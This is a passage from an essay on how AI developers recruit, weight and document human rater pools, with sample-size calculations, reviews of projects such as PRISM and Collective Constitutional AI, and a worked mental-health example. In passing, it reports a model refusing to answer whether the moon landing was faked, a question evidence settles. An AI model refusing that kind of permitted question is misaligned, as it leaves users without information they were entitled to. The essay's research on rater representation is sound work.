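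People whom the answers affect belong on the evaluative panel, and a random sample will not supply enough of them. If 5% of users have been in hospital with a mental illness, a pool of 400 will contain about 20 such people. On a question that divides them evenly, the margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 22 percentage points

Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points takes about 96 patients, so the developer has to look for them, perhaps through clinics and charities. Charities may send their most committed members, who are not typical patients. Reporting this group's ratings separately lets readers take that difference into account.

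The developer should also keep disagreement in the data by storing every rating with a code for the rater, instead of one verdict per answer. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most. Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no version of the same ratings, although the yes-or-no version left out neutral answers and so contained less data.

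Keeping disagreement is useful only if enough people judge each answer to reveal it. When users are evenly split, three raters will look unanimous

2 × 0.5³ = 25%

of the time. With ten raters this happens 0.2% of the time. The extra judgments cost money, and some of the disagreement they reveal will be carelessness. Test questions with known answers can identify careless raters without penalising unusual opinions. A chatbot still has to give some answer when people disagree, but the developer can choose it with the split in view.

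### How many raters it takes

Before relying on a pool, a developer should test whether its results would change with a different mix of people. Suppose it wants to know whether doctors and users differ on one yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular answer should send the user to her prescriber first. If the two groups' true shares are p₁ and p₂, the number of raters needed in each group is

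n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 45% and 55%,

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.10² ≈ 388

or about 390 raters in each group. A 5-point difference would take roughly four times as many.

The number falls if each rater judges many answers, because people's averages vary less than their single votes. With the 20-point spread between individuals assumed for the experiment on doctors' ratings, a 10-point gap between groups takes

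n = 2 × 7.84 × 20² / 10² ≈ 63

raters in each. But that tells the developer how the groups differ over a whole set of answers. To learn about one particular answer, it still needs about 390.

The developer can also use the same ratings to train several reward models in which professionals supply 10%, 50% or 90% of the comparisons, and count how many verdicts change. It should write down which groups it will compare before it looks at the data, because twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even when there are no real differences.

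A company with a lopsided pool may hope to repair it afterwards by weighting, which gives underrepresented people more influence. Survey companies do this routinely, but machine-learning researchers typically don't, according to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. It is an expensive repair. Suppose that 320 of 400 raters (80%) hold postgraduate degrees and that the target share is 15%. Each rater's weight is the group's target share divided by its share of the pool:

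postgraduates: 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.1875

others: 0.85 / 0.20 = 4.25

A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted raters who would provide the same precision:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

= (320 × 0.1875 + 80 × 4.25)² / (320 × 0.1875² + 80 × 4.25²)

= 400² / 1,456.25 ≈ 110

Weighting leaves the developer with the precision of 110 raters, though it paid 400. Recruiting 60 postgraduates and 340 others from the start would have kept the precision of all 400. Weighting also assumes that the 80 raters without postgraduate degrees resemble the people they stand for, which is doubtful if they signed up with a vendor that advertises for experts. If the filter admitted only postgraduates, weighting can't correct the pool, because it contains no one else to give more weight to.

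### What developers and researchers have tried

PRISM, the dataset by Kirk and colleagues, shows that a pool can be broad without being balanced by education. Participants talked with the models about subjects they chose, often controversial ones, and a code links each rating to the rater's profile. Kirk and colleagues tried to match the British and American samples, of about 300 people each, to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but they acknowledge that the dataset as a whole still skews White, Western and educated. They didn't train a model, but *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the raters' profiles for experiments on fitting models to individual users.

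A project at Meta found that language models' answers vary too little to reflect the range of people's preferences, a problem that better recruitment can't solve. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers that expressed different values. Their samples matched the population on education. People's preferences varied widely, but 21 language models responded to the same prompts so similarly that their answers fitted only 41% of those preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values.

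If every answer to the antidepressant question refers the user to her prescriber, even a perfectly representative pool can't choose a different one. Asking the model for four answers that reflect diverse values raised the 15% to 60%. In tests that used an AI judge in place of the raters, fine-tuned models then learned a chosen set of values much better. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, enough to show disagreement among raters.

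*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest evidence that public input can change a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each rule by multiplying its support in one group by its support in the other. The cutoff was about 0.72, the score of a rule with 85% support in both groups (0.85 × 0.85). A rule with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other scored 0.67 and failed.

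Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules that passed and another on its own principles, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It was also more likely to answer contentious questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it described the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

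*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects each of the two groups from the other, but not a small minority scattered across both. The process also discards rules that divide people, which may well include a rule about whether to send patients to a professional first.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. That model had itself learned from human preferences, so part of the agreement may come from earlier raters. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document without asking participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. It then decided itself which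 changes to make, adopting some and postponing or rejecting others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such public feedback as a continuing investment.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also had its participants write and rate criteria for good answers, which it turned into rubrics. In PRBench, only lawyers and finance professionals wrote and rated the criteria. One version of CoVal keeps about 15 criteria for each prompt, including contradictory ones. The other usually keeps four compatible ones and often reflects the dominant views. The two versions matched the crowd's overall ranking almost equally well, on 75% and 76% of pairs. Dropping the minority's criteria could still do harm, because an overall ranking doesn't show how badly an answer suits a minority.

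Chain of Alignment comes closest to the proposed standard, since it separates aims from facts. About 300 Americans discussed what answers about mental health should achieve. Seven mental health experts refined the aims, and about 300 more people voted on them. The final sets of aims had 96–98% support, and at least 92% in every demographic group the researchers checked, including groups defined by education. The experts then wrote rules for reaching the aims. An AI scored 65 answers by these rules, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with the experts' judgments.

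The near-unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because hardly anyone opposes keeping users safe. The difficulty comes when safety conflicts with independence. Konya and colleagues scored each rule by averaging its expected effects on all the aims, giving each aim equal weight. Neither the public nor the experts chose this way of settling such conflicts.

| Project | Who took part | Education in the sample | What changed in a model |
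|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Recorded but not matched to the census | None trained |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 raters in five countries | Affected pay, but the balanced subsets ignore it | Related tests changed models' values, using an AI judge |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Not used in selection | Less social bias, fewer refusals on contentious facts |
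| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | A wide spread, with no stated quota | Changes to the Model Spec, with no model comparison |
| Chain of Alignment | About 600 Americans and seven experts | Support reported by education | None trained |

### What to publish

The last requirement is to publish the pool's composition and the rules that produced it. Suitable templates already exist. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 as a standard description to accompany every language dataset. A data statement includes the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, first language, social status and relevant training. CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, is a list of questions for developers about which perspectives the task needed, how they sought those perspectives or screened them out, and how they treated disagreement. For a credential filter,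 these questions are more revealing than a data statement, because readers can't tell from a table of degrees why the developer wanted them.

Eckman and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers also release the instructions, examples and test questions, and state whether experts took part. They based this on a scheme that American pollsters started in 2014, in which members disclose their questions, recruitment and weighting. Member companies have been more accurate than other pollsters, although this may be because better companies are more willing to join.

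For a credentialed pool, the developer should also report the result of the skill test and the number of applicants who failed each stage of screening. Publishing the full screening test would let future applicants rehearse for it, so the developer can release a few retired questions and describe the rest.

European law requires much less. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they obtained and selected their data and, where applicable, how they looked for bias. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also describe their alignment and fine-tuning. The Act's voluntary code of practice includes a form with an entry for the methods and resources used to annotate data. All this documentation goes to regulators on request, not to the public.

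The Act requires a public summary of training content, and the European Commission's template for it covers post-training data. But the template concerns sources such as websites, licensed datasets and user data, and has no entry for raters' education or profession. As of late 2026, a developer can therefore comply with these rules without telling the public who judged its model's answers.

### A pool for mental health answers

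Suppose a developer wants to improve how its general chatbot answers American adults who ask about their mental health. For evaluative questions, it defines the target population as adult users who have asked about such matters in the past year. It surveys a random sample of them to learn their age, education and experience of treatment. (All the results in this example are invented.)

In the antidepressant case, a factual panel checks whether an answer recognises withdrawal, lists the signs of an emergency and gives safe advice about restarting the drug. In the test with planted errors, doctors and pharmacists catch 90% of the errors and lay raters with a fact sheet catch 60%, so the developer requires a medical or pharmacy licence. Therapists who cannot prescribe catch only 65%, so they don't qualify for questions about drugs, though they may for questions about therapy.

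The evaluative panel judges when an answer should send the user to a professional first. It has 400 users, with quotas for education, and at least 100 of them have taken psychiatric medication. A separate group of 100 clinicians with varied outlooks judges the same answers, but their votes are used only for comparison, not for training. Both groups read the same briefing, which clinicians with opposing views wrote together with patients.

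The developer prepares 200 pairs of answers, in each of which one answer refers first and the other does not. Each person judges 20 pairs, so about 40 users and 10 clinicians judge every pair. If individuals again differ by about 20 points, this design has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between users and clinicians of

2.8 × 20 × √(1/400 + 1/100) ≈ 6 points

The work takes each person two hours. At $150 an hour for clinicians and $28 for users, the lowest rate in Community Alignment, the wages are

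100 × 2 × $150 + 400 × 2 × $28 = $52,400

Users can also settle the conflicts that Chain of Alignment left to averaging. Suppose the clinicians expect a rule of always referring first to score 0.8 for safety and −0.6 for independence, on a scale from −1 (it hurts) to 1 (it helps). With equal weights the rule scores (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.1, and the developer adopts it. If users consider independence twice as important in cases that are not emergencies, it scores

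(0.8 − 2 × 0.6) / 3 = −0.13

and the developer drops it. The clinicians supply the expected effects, and the users supply the weights.

The published report could then fit on a page:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Target population | US adult users who asked about mental health in the past year |
| Factual panel | 30 licensed doctors and pharmacists, with the results of the skill test |
| Evaluative panel | 400 users, 32% of them graduates (35% in the target population) |
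| Screening | 90 of 1,100 applicants failed a test of reading and attention; no test of opinions |
| Users who preferred referral first | 46% (±2 points) |
| Users who had taken psychiatric medication | 39% (±4 points) |
| Clinicians, for comparison | 68% (±4 points) |
| Result if clinicians had a quarter of the votes | 51.5% |
| Developer's own rule | Always give a crisis line when a user describes a plan for suicide |

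The percentages are averages over all 200 pairs, and the 51.5% figure is 0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 68%. Anyone who thinks clinicians should have a quarter of the votes can see that this would turn a narrow majority against referral into a narrow majority for it.

### Cost, confidentiality and false answers

A bill of $52,400 is small for a large developer. Mercor says it pays its contractors that much in less than 20 minutes. But a developer would need many such panels, for different subjects and countries, and a small company could not afford them all. It makes sense to save the full procedure for questions where a mistake could do serious harm or where a small pilot has found that professionals and users disagree. Developers could also share panels, although this would make their models more alike.

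Confidentiality is a weaker objection to describing the rater pool. A developer may have good reason to hide which skills it is training, but it can wait until the model's release and then describe the pool without naming the vendor or revealing the prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic both published data on their raters' education in 2022.

Raters' privacy needs more care, because a table listing one female child psychiatrist over 60 in Vermont may identify her to her colleagues. The developer can merge categories until each contains at least ten people, and leave names with the vendor. Questions about a rater's own illness should be optional. Quotas may also raise legal problems, as OpenAI found when it could not hire its contractors on demographic criteria. Quotas for education and experience may be easier to defend than quotas for race or sex, but a lawyer would have to check each country's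 rules.

Some raters will give false answers about themselves. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed 148 workers on Mechanical Turk. About 52% said they answered questions about age untruthfully, and 32% said the same of questions about education. These are percentages of workers who sometimes lie, so the share of false answers in any one dataset could be much lower.

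Even a modest share does damage. If 10% of the people in each group really belong in the other, a true gap of 10 points will look like

10 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 8 points

and detecting it takes about 610 raters in each group instead of 390. Vendors can verify a licence, but it is harder to verify that someone has none, and a nurse who wants the work can leave hers off the form.

Most of the workers in the survey said they would lie if a question seemed to invade their privacy, and some feared that a requester would hold their education against them. A developer can give workers less reason to lie by explaining why it wants the information and promising that their answers will not affect their pay or future work. Meta could not have made that promise for Community Alignment, because it set pay partly by education.
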